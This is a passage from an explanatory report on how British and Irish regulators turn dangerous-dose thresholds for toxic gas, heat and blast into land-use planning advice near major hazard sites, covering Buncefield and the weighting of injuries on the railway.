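Pape and Nussey found a similar effect in their imaginary chlorine plant. Assuming that people took 60 minutes from the start of the release to leave their buildings raised the risk at middle distances, and they concluded that getting people out promptly after a cloud passes could help considerably. Assuming draughtier houses, with twice the air changes in calm weather and four times as many in ordinary weather, doubled or trebled the risk at middle distances. Their starting assumption for calm weather was 0.5 air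 changes per hour, a quarter of the Irish figure. Two assessors who agree on the SLOT load for chlorine could therefore still disagree considerably about the risk inside the same house.

### Predictions and real releases

Real chlorine releases offer a rough check on the whole calculation. *Review and Assessment of Chlorine Mammalian Lethality Data*, which analysed experiments on eight species from mice to sheep, reports that models have often predicted a much larger hazard area downwind than the one observed. It gives two possible reasons, which could both be true: the estimated lethal doses may be too low, or the models of how chlorine spreads may be wrong.

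The calculation probably depends partly on how the gas spreads. HSE used to model sudden releases of liquefied toxic gases with DENZ, a program from the late 1970s, and has compared it with a successor called DRIFT. For the chlorine, ammonia and sulphur dioxide releases HSE tested, DRIFT predicted a dangerous dose over a shorter distance than DENZ did, although the SLOT loads were the same.

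## How is the threshold set for heat and blast?

HSE's dangerous dose covers heat and blast as well as gas. Engineers usually quote it as 1,000 thermal dose units (tdu) for heat and 140 mbar for blast. Each gas has its own toxic load, but the heat figure is the same for petrol, propane and anything else that burns. It agrees well with the usual model of burn deaths. The blast figure is harder to defend because the harm depends mainly on the building people are in.

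### Thermal dose

A large fire can kill people well outside the flames, because it radiates heat. The thermal dose combines the intensity of that heat, *I*, in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), with the exposure time, *t*, in seconds:

thermal dose = *I*⁴ᐟ³ × *t*

Doubling the exposure time doubles the thermal dose, but doubling the intensity multiplies it by 2.5. Skin conducts heat inwards and the blood carries some of it away, so a given amount of heat does more damage if it arrives quickly. HSE's *Human Vulnerability to Thermal Radiation Offshore* (2004) recommends using a dose rather than a simple intensity limit to allow for this.

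Engineers usually quote 500 tdu as HSE's threshold for vulnerable people, such as young children and the elderly, and 1,800 tdu as the dose that kills half of an ordinary population. The 2004 offshore report put the dose for 50% deaths at 2,000 tdu instead. In terms of intensity, these doses work out as follows:

| Exposure | 500 tdu | 1,000 tdu | 2,000 tdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 32 kW/m² | 53 kW/m² | 89 kW/m² |
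| 10 seconds | 19 kW/m² | 32 kW/m² | 53 kW/m² |
| 30 seconds | 8.2 kW/m² | 14 kW/m² | 23 kW/m² |
| 60 seconds | 4.9 kW/m² | 8.2 kW/m² | 14 kW/m² |

The formula overstates the harm from weak heat. Strong sunshine delivers about 1 kW/m², so by the formula 17 minutes of it would be a dangerous dose. HSE's offshore guidance lists 1.6 kW/m² as survivable for up to 30 minutes, yet the formula gives about 3,400 tdu for that exposure, far above the dose supposed to kill half the people exposed. This hardly matters near a major fire, where the dangerous exposures last seconds or a minute or two.

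The Irish regulator, the Health & Safety Authority (HSA), proposed new planning guidance in March 2026. HSA's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* estimates deaths outdoors with a probit that Eisenberg and colleagues published in 1975:

*Y* = −14.9 + 2.56 ln(*I*¹·³³*t*).

This gives 1% deaths at about 960 tdu, which is 8.0 kW/m² for a minute or 6.8 kW/m² for 75 seconds. At HSE's 1,000 tdu it gives 1.3%. It gives 50% deaths at about 2,400 tdu, compared with HSE's 1,800 or 2,000. As with chlorine, the models give similar results near the threshold and differ more at higher doses, but the gap is much smaller here.

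At 500 tdu the same probit gives only about three deaths in 100,000. For that dose to kill about 1% of vulnerable people, they must be roughly twice as sensitive as the population the probit describes. This seems plausible, since older people often die of burns that a young adult would survive.

The close match at 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eisenberg's data came mainly from nuclear explosions, whose flash contains more visible light than the heat from a fuel fire. When HSE reviewed the existing criteria in 2004, it found that most of them ignored several factors critical to injuries offshore. It declined to recommend any probit, partly because the curve relating dose to harm was so uncertain, and instead gave doses for 1–5%, 50% and 100% deaths. So 1,000 tdu is consistent with a widely used model, but nobody has tested it against many real casualties of industrial fires.

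### How far can people run?

A pool of petrol may burn for hours, so the dose depends on how soon people get away. Crossthwaite (2008), in *Illustrative model of a risk based land use planning system*, assumed they run at 2.5 metres per second to a place 75 metres away, which takes 30 seconds. He was a consultant modelling a fuel depot for the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, and he adjusted his fire model so that its distances to 1,000 tdu would be similar to HSE's.

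For a pool 100 metres across, Crossthwaite calculated an intensity of 14 kW/m² at 110 metres from the centre. Someone who stood there for 30 seconds would receive about 1,000 tdu. He assumed that people would run and that the heat would weaken as they moved away, so he put the boundary for 1,000 tdu at 85 metres, 25 metres closer to the fire.

HSA also expects people to retreat, but by default it assumes one minute of exposure at constant intensity. At that duration, 8.0 kW/m² would kill 1% of the people exposed, whereas a 30-second exposure would need about 14 kW/m² to do the same. Neither assumption suits someone who uses a wheelchair or is carrying a child. A person who moves at half the speed Crossthwaite assumes spends twice as long in the heat, which is another reason for a lower threshold near a nursing home.

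Walls shield people indoors from the radiation until the building catches fire. HSA treats people inside as safe below 12.7 kW/m². Above 25.6 kW/m², it assumes that the building ignites quickly and everyone in it dies. Between these levels, it assumes that people have escaped outdoors and face the same risk as anyone else there. According to Eisenberg's probit, a minute outdoors at 20 kW/m² would kill nearly four in five people. Crossthwaite assumed that only one in ten people indoors would die at that intensity. HSA's figure looks too high, since people can often leave by the far side of a house and use it as a shield, but 10% is also an assumption. Two assessors who agree on the dangerous dose for heat could therefore still differ almost eightfold in their estimates of deaths.

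### Fireballs

If a tank of liquefied gas bursts and the gas ignites at once, it forms a fireball. The fireball gives off intense heat but burns out within 30 seconds, often within a few seconds, so people have little time to run and the fire has little time to ignite buildings.

HSE's current fireball model assumes that the fireball reaches full size instantly, stays on the ground and radiates at a constant rate until it vanishes, whereas real fireballs grow and rise. HSE's *Revised fireball and jet fire models for pipelines* (2026) proposes a more realistic version, along with changes to the model for jet fires, the long flames that burn where gas escapes under pressure. HSE researchers ran the new models for 584 natural gas pipelines. The outer planning zone shrank by 28.5% on average and the middle zone by 10%, while the inner zone stayed the same. For 17 pipelines carrying other substances,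 the middle and outer zones grew slightly on average. A more realistic fire model can therefore move a planning boundary a long way even if the threshold for dangerous heat stays the same.

Ireland's HSA proposes a separate rule for people indoors during a fireball in *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning*. It would count everyone indoors as killed where the heat exceeds 35 kW/m², and nobody below that level. The regulator explains that buildings generally protect people from such a short fire, unless the heat is strong enough to set a house and its contents alight rapidly.

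For a ten-second fireball at 36 kW/m², the rule counts everyone in a house as dead, while Eisenberg's probit gives about 4% deaths among people in the garden. At 34 kW/m², the rule counts everyone in the house as surviving, while the probit gives about 2% deaths in the garden. The rule is easy to apply and probably cautious close to the fire, but it doesn't reflect a gradual increase in danger.

### Blast and buildings

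An explosion sends out a wave of overpressure, which is pressure above atmospheric pressure. The planning criteria use the peak overpressure and don't account for how long it lasts. Engineers usually quote HSE's figures as 600, 140 and 70 mbar for the inner, middle and outer zones, with 140 mbar as the dangerous dose.

People in the open can withstand more than this. HSE's offshore guidance gives 210 mbar as survivable outdoors, with a negligible chance of death and no loss of the ability to escape. It puts the first deaths at 250–350 mbar and 50% deaths at 500 mbar. Some victims die because the blast throws them against something hard, and the guidance puts the first deaths from such impacts at 6.4 metres per second. HSA's outdoor probit has a different shape:

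*Y* = 1.47 + 1.35 ln(*P*),

where *P* is the overpressure in pounds per square inch, each equal to about 69 mbar. It gives 1% deaths at 168 mbar, 10% at 365 and 50% at 942. At 500 mbar, where HSE expects half of the people to die, the probit gives about 20%.

The main danger to people indoors is the building, because pressure they could survive outdoors may shatter the windows or bring down the roof. HSA warns that using its outdoor probit for people inside could seriously underestimate the risk, because the equation ignores collapse. It instead uses curves from the UK Chemical Industries Association, which cover four kinds of building, from hardened structures to timber cabins. For a typical brick house, the curve gives 1% deaths at 50 mbar and 5% at 100 mbar.

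Crossthwaite applied these curves in pressure bands. The table below combines his figures for a brick house with HSA's damage descriptions and outdoor probit results.

| Overpressure | Typical damage to houses | Deaths in a brick house | Deaths outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mbar | windows usually shatter | 1–3% | 0.02% |
| 140 mbar | close to partial collapse of walls and roofs | 7–10% | 0.5% |
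| 600 mbar | nearly complete destruction | about 53% | 27% |

On these figures, 140 mbar is a reasonable dangerous dose for someone in a garden but much too high for someone in a house. It would kill seven to ten of every hundred people indoors instead of one. HSE's typical resident is at home all day, so the indoor figure matters more.

The industry curve may overstate the danger, since HSA describes it as reasonably conservative. Crossthwaite also used figures from BEAST, a program that estimates the damage to different types of building. At 140–150 mbar, the estimated chance of death was 0.9% for one type, 14% for another and 16% for a third. So 140 mbar may well be right for some buildings, but no single pressure corresponds to 1% deaths in all of them.

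Which type of building is safer depends on the strength of the blast. In the industry curves that Crossthwaite used, an office block is safer than a house below 150 mbar but more dangerous above 350 mbar, where 65% of its occupants die compared with 53% in a house. After the Buncefield explosions, HSE commissioned a review of its planning advice that drew on evidence about how blast affects people in buildings. Both options in HSE's *Revised land use planning arrangements around large scale petroleum depots* would have restricted development more than the existing rules.

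The choice of pressure also has a large effect on the map. For a vapour cloud the size of the one at Buncefield, Crossthwaite's upper estimates of the distance from the centre are 318 metres for 160 mbar, 528 metres for 80 mbar and 783 metres for 30 mbar. His lower estimates are 220, 293 and 463 metres. By interpolation, lowering the threshold from 140 mbar to 50 would move the line outwards by between 130 and 290 metres. By contrast, his boundaries for 1,000 and 1,800 tdu around the largest pool fire are only 15 metres apart.

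### Flying fragments

A bursting pressure vessel also throws out pieces of metal, which can travel several hundred metres. In its existing guidance, HSA says the risk from these projectiles is not significant for planning. It now accepts that this would not be correct for sites with pressure vessels, such as depots that fill gas cylinders.

The proposed rule is based on distance alone, not blast pressure. For a cylinder, the chance that a fragment kills a person outdoors falls from 100% at 1 metre to 0.01% at 200 metres, and people indoors are safe. For larger vessels, the chance falls to 0.01% at 600 metres and applies indoors too, presumably because heavy fragments can break through walls.

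HSA's draft says that the chance "decreases logarithmically" between these points, which could mean two things. If each doubling of the distance divides the chance by the same factor, the chance of death 100 metres from a large vessel is about 0.13%. If each doubling subtracts the same amount, it is about 28%. The first reading seems far more likely, but the final guidance ought to include the equation. With a typical failure rate of 0.5 cpm for each vessel, a chance of 0.13% adds less than 0.001 cpm to the risk of a person 100 metres away, which hardly matters for a single tank but might for a yard full of cylinders.

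A pressure threshold can't represent the danger from flying fragments. Everyone at the same distance from an explosion experiences roughly the same pressure, but a fragment may kill one person and miss their neighbour. No dose of fragments would severely distress almost everyone, seriously injure some and kill 1%. An assessor could still include fragments in HSE's calculation by treating any serious strike as a dangerous dose and multiplying the yearly chance of an explosion by the chance of being hit. The result would be close to a risk of death, since few people would survive a direct hit from a large piece of a tank.

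Fragments can also cause further accidents. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for liquefied petroleum gas warns that pressure and missiles from one exploding vessel are likely to damage others. This affects how often accidents happen as well as how much harm each one does, so even a perfect harm criterion wouldn't account for it.

### Are the three dangerous doses equivalent?

HSE wanted one description of harm partly so that it could apply the same test to a chlorine store and a fuel depot. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board warned in *Recommendations on land use* that two events may look similar when measured by dangerous dose but kill very different numbers of people.

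Suppose only one accident could affect a house, with a yearly chance of 10 cpm, and it would only just reach HSE's threshold there. HSE's figure for the house is then 10 cpm, whatever the hazard. The risk of death is about 0.1 cpm if the hazard is chlorine or heat. If it is a blast of 140 mbar, the risk of death is 0.7 to 1 cpm for someone inside, based on the industry curve, and 0.05 cpm for someone in the garden, based on the outdoor probit.

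Flash fires fit the dangerous dose scheme worst. A flash fire is a cloud of gas that burns without exploding. HSA assumes that it kills everyone outdoors within the flammable cloud and nobody beyond it, so there is no surrounding zone where 1% of people die. For someone outdoors, a 10 cpm risk of being caught in a flash fire is therefore a 10 cpm risk of death.

Deaths also rise at different rates above the thresholds. By HSE's figures, killing half the people exposed takes a heat intensity only 55% to 70% above the dangerous dose, but double the concentration of chlorine over a half-hour exposure. By HSA's outdoor probit, blast pressure has to rise almost sevenfold from 140 mbar to kill the same share. For people in a brick house, about two and a half times 140 mbar is probably enough.

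Heat and blast also cause different injuries from toxic gas. At Graniteville, hospitals admitted about eight people for each person who died. Crossthwaite assumed that people in the BEAST building types were twice as likely to be seriously injured as killed. Hospital admission isn't the same as serious injury, but a blast that brings down walls probably leaves fewer injured survivors per death than a gas release does. Those survivors may have crushed limbs or eyes damaged by glass, and people who survive severe burns may need skin grafts and live with scars. HSE's description includes prolonged treatment but not permanent disability, so two accidents could both fit it even if one left survivors with much worse lasting injuries.

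Crossthwaite objected that this way of measuring risk makes it impossible to add up the risks from sites with different hazards. A council can add 5 cpm from a chlorine store to 5 cpm from a fuel depot and get 10 cpm of "a dangerous dose or worse", but it can't work out from that total how likely a resident is to die, or how badly hurt the survivors would be.

Estimates of accident frequency can differ by more than these mismatches. Crossthwaite had two sources for how often a petrol tank at his depot would overflow badly. One implied once in 110 years and the other once in 4,200, a nearly fortyfold difference, while the estimates of deaths in a brick house differ tenfold. However, an error in frequency could make a site look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If the industry curve is right, the 140 mbar threshold makes brick houses look too safe near every site that can explode.

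## How does the threshold become advice to build or not to build?

Suppose a council receives an application for 30 houses on a 1.2-hectare field near a chlorine store. The council enters the details into HSE's Planning Advice Web App, which has handled most of these requests since 2015, and learns whether HSE advises against the scheme. That advice is based on a map of zones that HSE drew when the operator applied for consent to keep chlorine there.

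### From accidents to contours

To make the map, HSE chooses a representative set of foreseeable accidents at the site. For their imaginary chlorine plant, Pape and Nussey reduced every possible pipe failure to two cases, a complete break and a split equivalent to a 13 mm hole. HSE then works out how often each accident would bring a dangerous dose to a particular point.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a storage vessel has a 4 cpm chance of bursting each year, and that the wind would carry a dangerous dose to the field in 15% of bursts. This adds 0.6 cpm to the yearly risk at the field. A broken pipe is more likely, at 20 cpm, but would send a dangerous dose to the field in only 2% of cases, adding 0.4 cpm. If no other accident could reach the field, the total risk there is 1 cpm.

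HSE repeats this for points all around the site and draws contours joining those where the risk is 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm. The risk is above 10 cpm in the inner zone, between 1 and 10 in the middle zone, and between 0.3 and 1 in the outer zone. The outermost contour marks the consultation distance. Some risk remains beyond it, but HSE considers that risk too low to affect a planning decision.

Close to the plant Pape and Nussey studied, most of the risk came from failed gaskets, split pipes and leaking hoses. Beyond 300 metres, it came mainly from burst vessels. Few plants have their own records of such large releases, so assessors take general failure rates and adjust them by judgement. When Pape and Nussey assumed vessel failures were ten times as frequent, the risk fell to a given low level only at twice the distance. Very stable air, which lets a cloud travel a long way without thinning out,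 occurred only 17% of the time but tended to dominate the risk beyond 200 metres.

HSE assumes that the site holds the largest quantity its consent allows, because the operator could bring in that much at any time. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board pointed out in 2008 that this can be far more than the site stores, and that a consent remains in force after the business closes unless a minister revokes it. A nearby development can therefore be refused because of chemicals that are not on the site. Dartford Borough Council refused permission for 96 homes because much of the land lay in an inner zone based on what Glaxo Smith Kline was entitled to store nearby, according to the judgment in *Unicoin (Dartford) Ltd, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*.

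### Sensitivity levels and the decision matrix

HSE sorts developments into four sensitivity levels. Level 1 covers the normal working population, Level 2 the general public, Level 3 vulnerable people, and Level 4 large examples of Level 3 as well as very large outdoor events. Size can move a scheme up or down a level. The web app then reads the advice from a matrix:

| Level | Typical developments | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
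|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small workplaces, car parks, one or two homes | does not advise against | does not advise against | does not advise against |
| 2 | 3 to 30 homes, small hotels, medium-sized shops | advises against | does not advise against | does not advise against |
| 3 | more than 30 homes, schools, small nursing homes | advises against | advises against | does not advise against |
| 4 | large hospitals and schools, crowds of over 1,000 outdoors | advises against | advises against | advises against |

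Suppose the field is just inside the middle zone, where the risk is 1 cpm. The 30 houses would have a density of 25 per hectare, below the limit of 40, so they are Level 2 and HSE does not advise against them. Adding a thirty-first house, or building the original 30 on 0.7 hectares, would make the scheme Level 3, and HSE would advise against all of it.

A primary school on the same field would be Level 3, and HSE would advise against it. HSE would accept the school in the outer zone if its site were no larger than 1.4 hectares. A larger school is Level 4, which HSE advises against in all three zones.

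The risk figure is 1 cpm in both cases. HSE calculates it for a typical house resident, even if the people on the field would be seven-year-olds who are there only during school hours. HSE accounts for vulnerability, numbers and the difficulty of evacuation through the sensitivity level, which determines how much risk it will accept. It doesn't lower the dangerous dose for children or multiply the risk by the number of pupils. In effect, the matrix sets a ceiling of 10 cpm for Level 2, 1 cpm for Level 3 and 0.3 cpm for Level 4, with no ceiling for Level 1.

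Using one map for houses, schools and factories is practical, because a separate dangerous dose for children would need new toxicology for every substance and a second map for every site. But the adjustment is crude. A school needs a risk ten times lower than a small housing estate does, whether the gas next door is slightly or much more harmful to children. And 31 houses full of healthy adults get the same treatment as a nursery, because one scale represents both the number of people and their frailty.

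A scheme's small size can also count in its favour. HSE does not advise against one or two new homes, even in the inner zone, because they add very few people. A family in one of these homes may face a risk of 20 cpm, the same as if the house were one of thirty.

Several further rules deal with awkward cases:

- A scheme that crosses a zone boundary normally counts as being in the inner of the two zones. It counts as being in the outer one if less than 10% of its area is over the line, or if only gardens, parking and the like are.
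- Near two hazardous sites, HSE uses the stricter of the two zones. It doesn't add the risks. A small school at 0.9 cpm from each of two sites is in the outer zone of both, so HSE doesn't advise against it, although the total of 1.8 cpm would put it in the middle zone of a single site.
- An extension that adds no more than 10% to the number of people drops one level. A school in the middle zone can therefore add a classroom that HSE would have advised against as part of a new school.
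- Temporary buildings get no allowance for being temporary.

Fixed limits give developers a reason to split their schemes. Someone who wants 60 houses in the middle zone could apply for 30 and then for another 30. The web app can't take account of earlier applications, and national guidance leaves it to councils to notice the split and consult HSE.

### Scoring a development by its size

HSE has also used a more graduated method. Carter and colleagues explain that in 2001 it considered schemes in the middle zone on their merits, with the help of a score called the Scaled Risk Integral:

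score = (*P* × *R* × *T*) ÷ *A*, where *P* = (*n* + *n*²) ÷ 2.

Here *n* is the number of people at the development, *R* is the yearly risk, in cpm, of a dangerous dose or worse, *T* is the share of the time people are there, and *A* is the area in hectares. If the 30 houses have 75 residents, *P* is (75 + 5,625) ÷ 2 = 2,850. With *R* and *T* both at 1, the score is 2,850 ÷ 1.2 = 2,375. Carter and colleagues give about 2,500 for the same scheme, and HSE used that score as the boundary for "significant" risk. A score above 35,000 marked a development as incompatible with the hazardous site.

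The expression for *P* comes from HSE's risk integral, which multiplies each number of casualties *N* by the frequency of accidents that harm *N* or more people, then adds the results. Suppose that any accident reaching the houses harms all 75 residents at once. The frequency is then *R* for every *N* from 1 to 75, so the total is *R* × (1 + 2 + … + 75), or 2,850*R*. Seventy-five separate accidents, each harming one person with frequency *R*, would total only 75*R*.

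The score therefore treats one large accident as much worse than many small ones with the same total number of casualties. Carter and colleagues thought this weighting appropriate. HSE later commissioned a study of how the public reacts to disasters. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports the study's conclusion that opinion was, on balance, against building extra aversion to large accidents into the numbers. O'Donnell, an HSE specialist, also noted that scores of this kind are hard to interpret and become less accurate for accidents with many casualties.

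HSE adjusted *n* for vulnerability, doubling the number of people for children and the elderly and dividing it by four for workers. Because *P* grows roughly with the square of *n*, doubling the count nearly quadruples the score. A primary school with 210 pupils on the same field would have an *n* of 420. If the pupils are there for 14% of the year, the score is about 10,300, more than four times that of the houses. Seventy-five office workers would score little more than 30.

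The square also gives developers a reason to split a scheme. Sixty houses on 2.4 hectares would score about 4,700, well into the "significant" range, while two separate schemes of 30 would each score 2,375. Because the score is divided by area, spreading the same 75 people over twice the land halves it, even if one cloud of gas could still reach them all.

The present limit of 30 homes probably comes from this calculation, but the matrix applies it across the whole middle zone, where the risk varies tenfold. Thirty homes on 0.75 hectares next to the inner zone would score almost 38,000. In 2001 HSE would have automatically advised against a development with that score, but under the matrix it doesn't advise against those homes.

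Neither the matrix nor the score takes account of people who already live nearby. A proposal for 30 houses gets the same advice beside an empty marsh as beside a crowded town, although the same accident would be far worse in the town. According to O'Donnell, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its limit for accidents that could harm 50 or more people.

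### The older method, and where it survives

Before HSE used risk contours, it based its advice on a "cordon sanitaire", a blanket distance chosen very cautiously. It then worked out how far the effects of particular accidents would reach, and only later added their likelihood. *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, by Barrell, an HSE specialist at the time, describes these changes up to the end of 1984.

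The approach based on reach became known as the protection concept. An assessor picks one severe accident, calculates how far away it could deliver a dangerous dose, and uses that distance to set the zones. This is meant to protect people almost completely from smaller, more likely accidents and to give them worthwhile protection from the worst one. The assessor judges roughly which accidents are plausible but doesn't calculate a yearly chance of harm.

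This method has some merit. Barrell thought no one would want a hospital or school within reach of the fireball from a tank of liquefied gas, however remote the chance of an explosion. The method is also cheap and doesn't depend on failure rates that nobody knows well. But HSE itself listed serious objections in 1989: the choice of worst accident is somewhat arbitrary, words such as "worthwhile" are vague, the zones can be needlessly large, and nobody can compare the resulting protection with the other risks people run.

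HSE lost a case at Pheasants Wood in Fleetwood, Lancashire, in 1980 because of these weaknesses. It had based its argument only on what a release of toxic gas would do, and the development went ahead. *The history of land use planning* (2019), published by UKOPA, the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, says this forced HSE to take likelihood into account. UKOPA calls it a court case, while the Buncefield Board attributes the change to criticism at an unnamed public inquiry, quite possibly the same dispute.

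It made sense to start with toxic gas, because a large chlorine release can be dangerous several kilometres away and a cordon drawn around the worst case could cover a whole town. Fires and explosions have a shorter reach, and each site can have several kinds, which makes the full calculation harder. In 2008 the Board found that most of the sites still using the older method, about 650, stored flammable materials such as petrol and liquefied petroleum gas. Carter and colleagues say that at a small gas depot, for example, HSE might consider only the fireball from the main storage tank, which could burst after about 15 minutes in a jet of flame.

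On maps of this kind, the three boundaries mark three degrees of harm from one accident, such as three levels of blast pressure. They don't correspond to 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm, although the web app applies the same matrix to them. A council therefore can't tell from the word "middle" how likely an accident is, and no one can add such a zone to a risk contour from another part of the same site.

HSE now sets the zones around pipelines partly by risk and partly by a fixed distance. For a gas pipeline 24 inches across, at a pressure of 70 bar, the industry's minimum distance to buildings is 77 metres. HSE originally set the zones at two, three and four times that distance, or 154, 231 and 308 metres. It later based the middle and outer zones on risk. For most pipelines, the risk stays below 10 cpm even directly above the pipe, so a strict calculation would give them no inner zone. HSE uses the minimum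 building distance instead, which probably explains why the inner zones stayed the same when HSE researchers recently tried new fire models.

UKOPA argued that there should in theory be no inner zone where the risk does not reach 10 cpm. This is consistent, but it would mean HSE did not object to 30 houses right beside a high-pressure gas main. Keeping a minimum distance seems sensible, given how uncertain the failure rates are.

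### The explosion missing from Buncefield's map

The Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead had about nine homes on its edge when it opened in 1968. Houses, schools and offices spread towards it over the following decades. HSE set a standard consultation distance of 250 metres in 1983, cut it to 190 after a closer assessment in 1996, and cut it again to 185 in 2001. By then the inner zone ended at 120 metres and the middle zone at 135. Between 1991 and 2005 HSE advised on 28 applications for development nearby and advised against four of them.

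All these distances were based on the assumption of a pool fire. In the later versions, HSE assumed that the largest petrol tank would fail suddenly and that some of the fuel would surge over the bund, the wall around the tank that contains spills, and burn outside it. On 11 December 2005, a cloud of petrol vapour exploded instead. According to the Board, neither the industry nor the regulators had considered such an explosion credible at a depot of this kind, so HSE's advice didn't allow for one.

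Changing the harm criterion would not have corrected this mistake. An accident that isn't on the assessor's list adds nothing to the result, whether they count dangerous doses, deaths or weighted injuries. HSE already had a threshold for blast, but its assessment of Buncefield didn't include an explosion. The protection method made the mistake more serious because the whole map depended on choosing the right accident. A full risk calculation would also have left out the explosion if nobody believed it could happen.

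HSE responded with special zones for new development around large petrol depots. They apply where petrol is in tanks more than 5 metres high that fill faster than 100 cubic metres an hour, as HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* explains. The distances run from the bund:

| Zone | Outer edge | Highest level HSE does not advise against |
|---|---|---|
| Development Proximity Zone | 150 m | 0 |
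| Inner | 250 m | 1 |
| Middle | 300 m | 2 |
| Outer | 400 m | 3 |

Level 0 is new and covers places that are "not normally occupied". A storage building qualifies if no more than three workers are there at once and it is occupied for no more than two hours a day in total. An open car park for up to 500 cars qualifies, but a multi-storey one doesn't, partly because its structure could confine a burning cloud. The 10% allowance for schemes that cross a boundary doesn't apply in the new zone.

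If both sets of distances start from the same point, the council would not have consulted HSE before the explosion about 15 houses 200 metres from the tanks, because they would have been too far away. HSE would now advise against them. It would also now advise against a small office at 140 metres, which it would have accepted before.

HSE did not derive these distances from a calculated risk of 10, 1 or 0.3 cpm. The Board says HSE extended the consultation distance to cover the area damaged at Buncefield, as an interim measure until researchers understood the explosion better. The 150-metre zone came from the *Review of significance of societal risk*, which HSE had commissioned. The reviewer called the zone a precautionary approach and concluded that, with strict control in the inner zone, HSE would need no further limits on societal risk. The Board, by contrast, wanted planners to take societal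 risk into account around every major hazard site.

The Board accepted that caution was justified but warned that it could hold back development even where an operator had made an overflow much less likely. HSE's definition partly addresses this concern, because the special zones don't apply to a depot fitted with an enclosed system that carries any overflow to a safe place.

### The rules today

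The interim zones have lasted, and HSE's current methodology still refers to the 150-metre zone. It also still uses the dangerous dose, which the Board had wanted to replace with the risk of death. Recent amendments have been minor. HSE added self-storage units to the list of workplaces in 2022 and landscaped areas to the outdoor developments in 2024. In 2025 it clarified that cycle paths, bridleways and footpaths are generally Level 1.

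A wider reform could affect HSE's role in England. The UK government's *Reforms to the statutory consultee system* (November 2025) proposed removing certain bodies from the list that councils must consult and reviewing what the remaining ones advise on. In its response, updated in August 2026, the government complained that consultees' advice was too often late or out of proportion to what a development needed. It plans to lay draft regulations before Parliament "in due course", according to the consultation's outcome page. Unless new regulations change this, councils must still consult HSE about development near major hazard sites, as set out in a 2015 order.

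## How does weighting injuries work, and would it judge the same accident differently?

In HSE's calculation, a gas cloud that would put a few people from a street in hospital can count for exactly as much as one that would kill most of them. Injury weighting keeps these outcomes apart. The assessor counts deaths and injuries separately, multiplies the number of injuries of each kind by a fraction that stands for how bad they are compared with a death, and adds the results to the deaths. The total is in fatality equivalents:

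fatality equivalents = deaths + the sum of (weight × number of injuries) over all injury classes.

A common weighting counts ten serious injuries as one death, so each serious injury has a weight of 0.1. Suppose an accident kills 2 people, seriously injures 30 and slightly injures 400. If each slight injury has a weight of 0.005, the total is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 fatality equivalents.

Planners deal with future accidents, so the assessor multiplies each accident's total by its yearly chance and adds the products. An accident with a chance of 10 cpm and a total of 7 contributes 0.00007 fatality equivalents a year. If every injury has a weight of zero, the sum is what risk analysts call the potential loss of life, which Crossthwaite calculated for his model of the Buncefield depot. He mentions that some analysts raise the number of deaths in each accident to a power so that large accidents count for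 more, but that choice is separate from how to weight injuries.

### Weights on the railway

Britain's rail companies measure safety this way. Their joint safety body, RSSB, calls the measure "fatalities and weighted injuries". According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the injury classes and weights changed on 21 January 2021, mainly to match the 2013 version of RIDDOR, the regulations that set which injuries British employers must report.

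The industry's injury classes had come to differ from those in law. In 2012 the government raised the threshold for reporting a worker's minor injury from three days off normal work to seven, but the industry kept using three in its own statistics, as RSSB explains. The 2013 regulations then replaced "major injury" with "specified injury", which covers slightly different cases. Again the industry stayed with the old class, to keep its figures comparable from year to year.

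The rail industry's database now holds two weighted scores for each casualty, one under the 1995 definitions and one under the 2013 definitions. Chenneour-Adams, in *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions*, explains that the original data field still gives the 1995 score so that old reports keep working. An analyst who mixed the two scores could mistake a change in definitions for a change in safety.

Injury counts also depend on people reporting their injuries, while deaths are much harder to misclassify or leave out. RSSB (2011) reviewed injury reporting at Network Rail, the company that runs the tracks, and re-assessed its numbers of major and lost-time injuries.

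Weighting injuries takes trouble, but it gives the railway a measure that responds to more than a handful of deaths. In 2024/25, 85 road collisions injured rail workers, 18 more than the year before. None of the work-related driving that RSSB covers caused a death, so a count of deaths would have missed these collisions. RSSB thinks that in many of them only chance prevented something worse.

A weighted total can also serve as a criterion. Each year the rail regulator divides deaths and weighted serious injuries by a measure of the amount of activity, then compares the results with national reference values. In 2020 it found that the law gave two inconsistent sets of these divisors and had to choose one, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Indicators*. The regulator assesses passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers and others separately as well as society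 as a whole, so a good year for passengers can't hide a bad one for employees. This version of the measure leaves out slight injuries.

All these figures come from past injuries. A planner deciding about houses near a chlorine store has no such record and must forecast the injuries.

### Where a weight comes from

Some weights come from cost-benefit analysis. An organisation that puts one money value on preventing a death and another on preventing an injury has implicitly set a weight. If the values were £2 million for a death and £100,000 for a serious injury (invented figures), the weight would be 0.05. HSE uses money values for both when it compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefits. RSSB has a value for deaths, which it updated in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. Raising the value for deaths without raising the values for injuries in proportion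 would lower every injury weight.

Every method requires someone to judge how bad an injury is compared with dying. This is difficult partly because one class covers very different injuries. Suppose people give a broken arm a weight of 0.01 and blindness a weight of 0.5. If a class contains 90 broken arms and 10 cases of blindness, the average weight is 0.059. With 50 of each, it is 0.255. A weight that suits the falls and collisions of railway work may therefore be wrong for chlorine, which damages lungs, or for an explosion, which drives glass into people's eyes.

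The assessor also has to forecast the number of injuries in each class. For toxic gases this is the hardest part, because HSE relies on animal experiments that mostly record deaths.

### HSE's own casualty counts

HSE already has a rough way to make such a forecast but doesn't use it to draw planning zones. Operators of large hazardous sites must write safety reports that estimate how many people each possible major accident would affect, including how many would die. For a toxic release, HSE suggests counting everyone inside the contour where the dose reaches the SLOD load as dead, and everyone between the SLOD and SLOT contours as injured.

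Some people inside the SLOD contour would survive, but HSE assumes that about as many people would die outside it, provided the population is evenly spread. HSE calls the SLOT contour a "pragmatic limit" for injuries.

The two contours are enough to calculate fatality equivalents. In this invented example, two releases each expose 220 people to a dangerous dose or worse:

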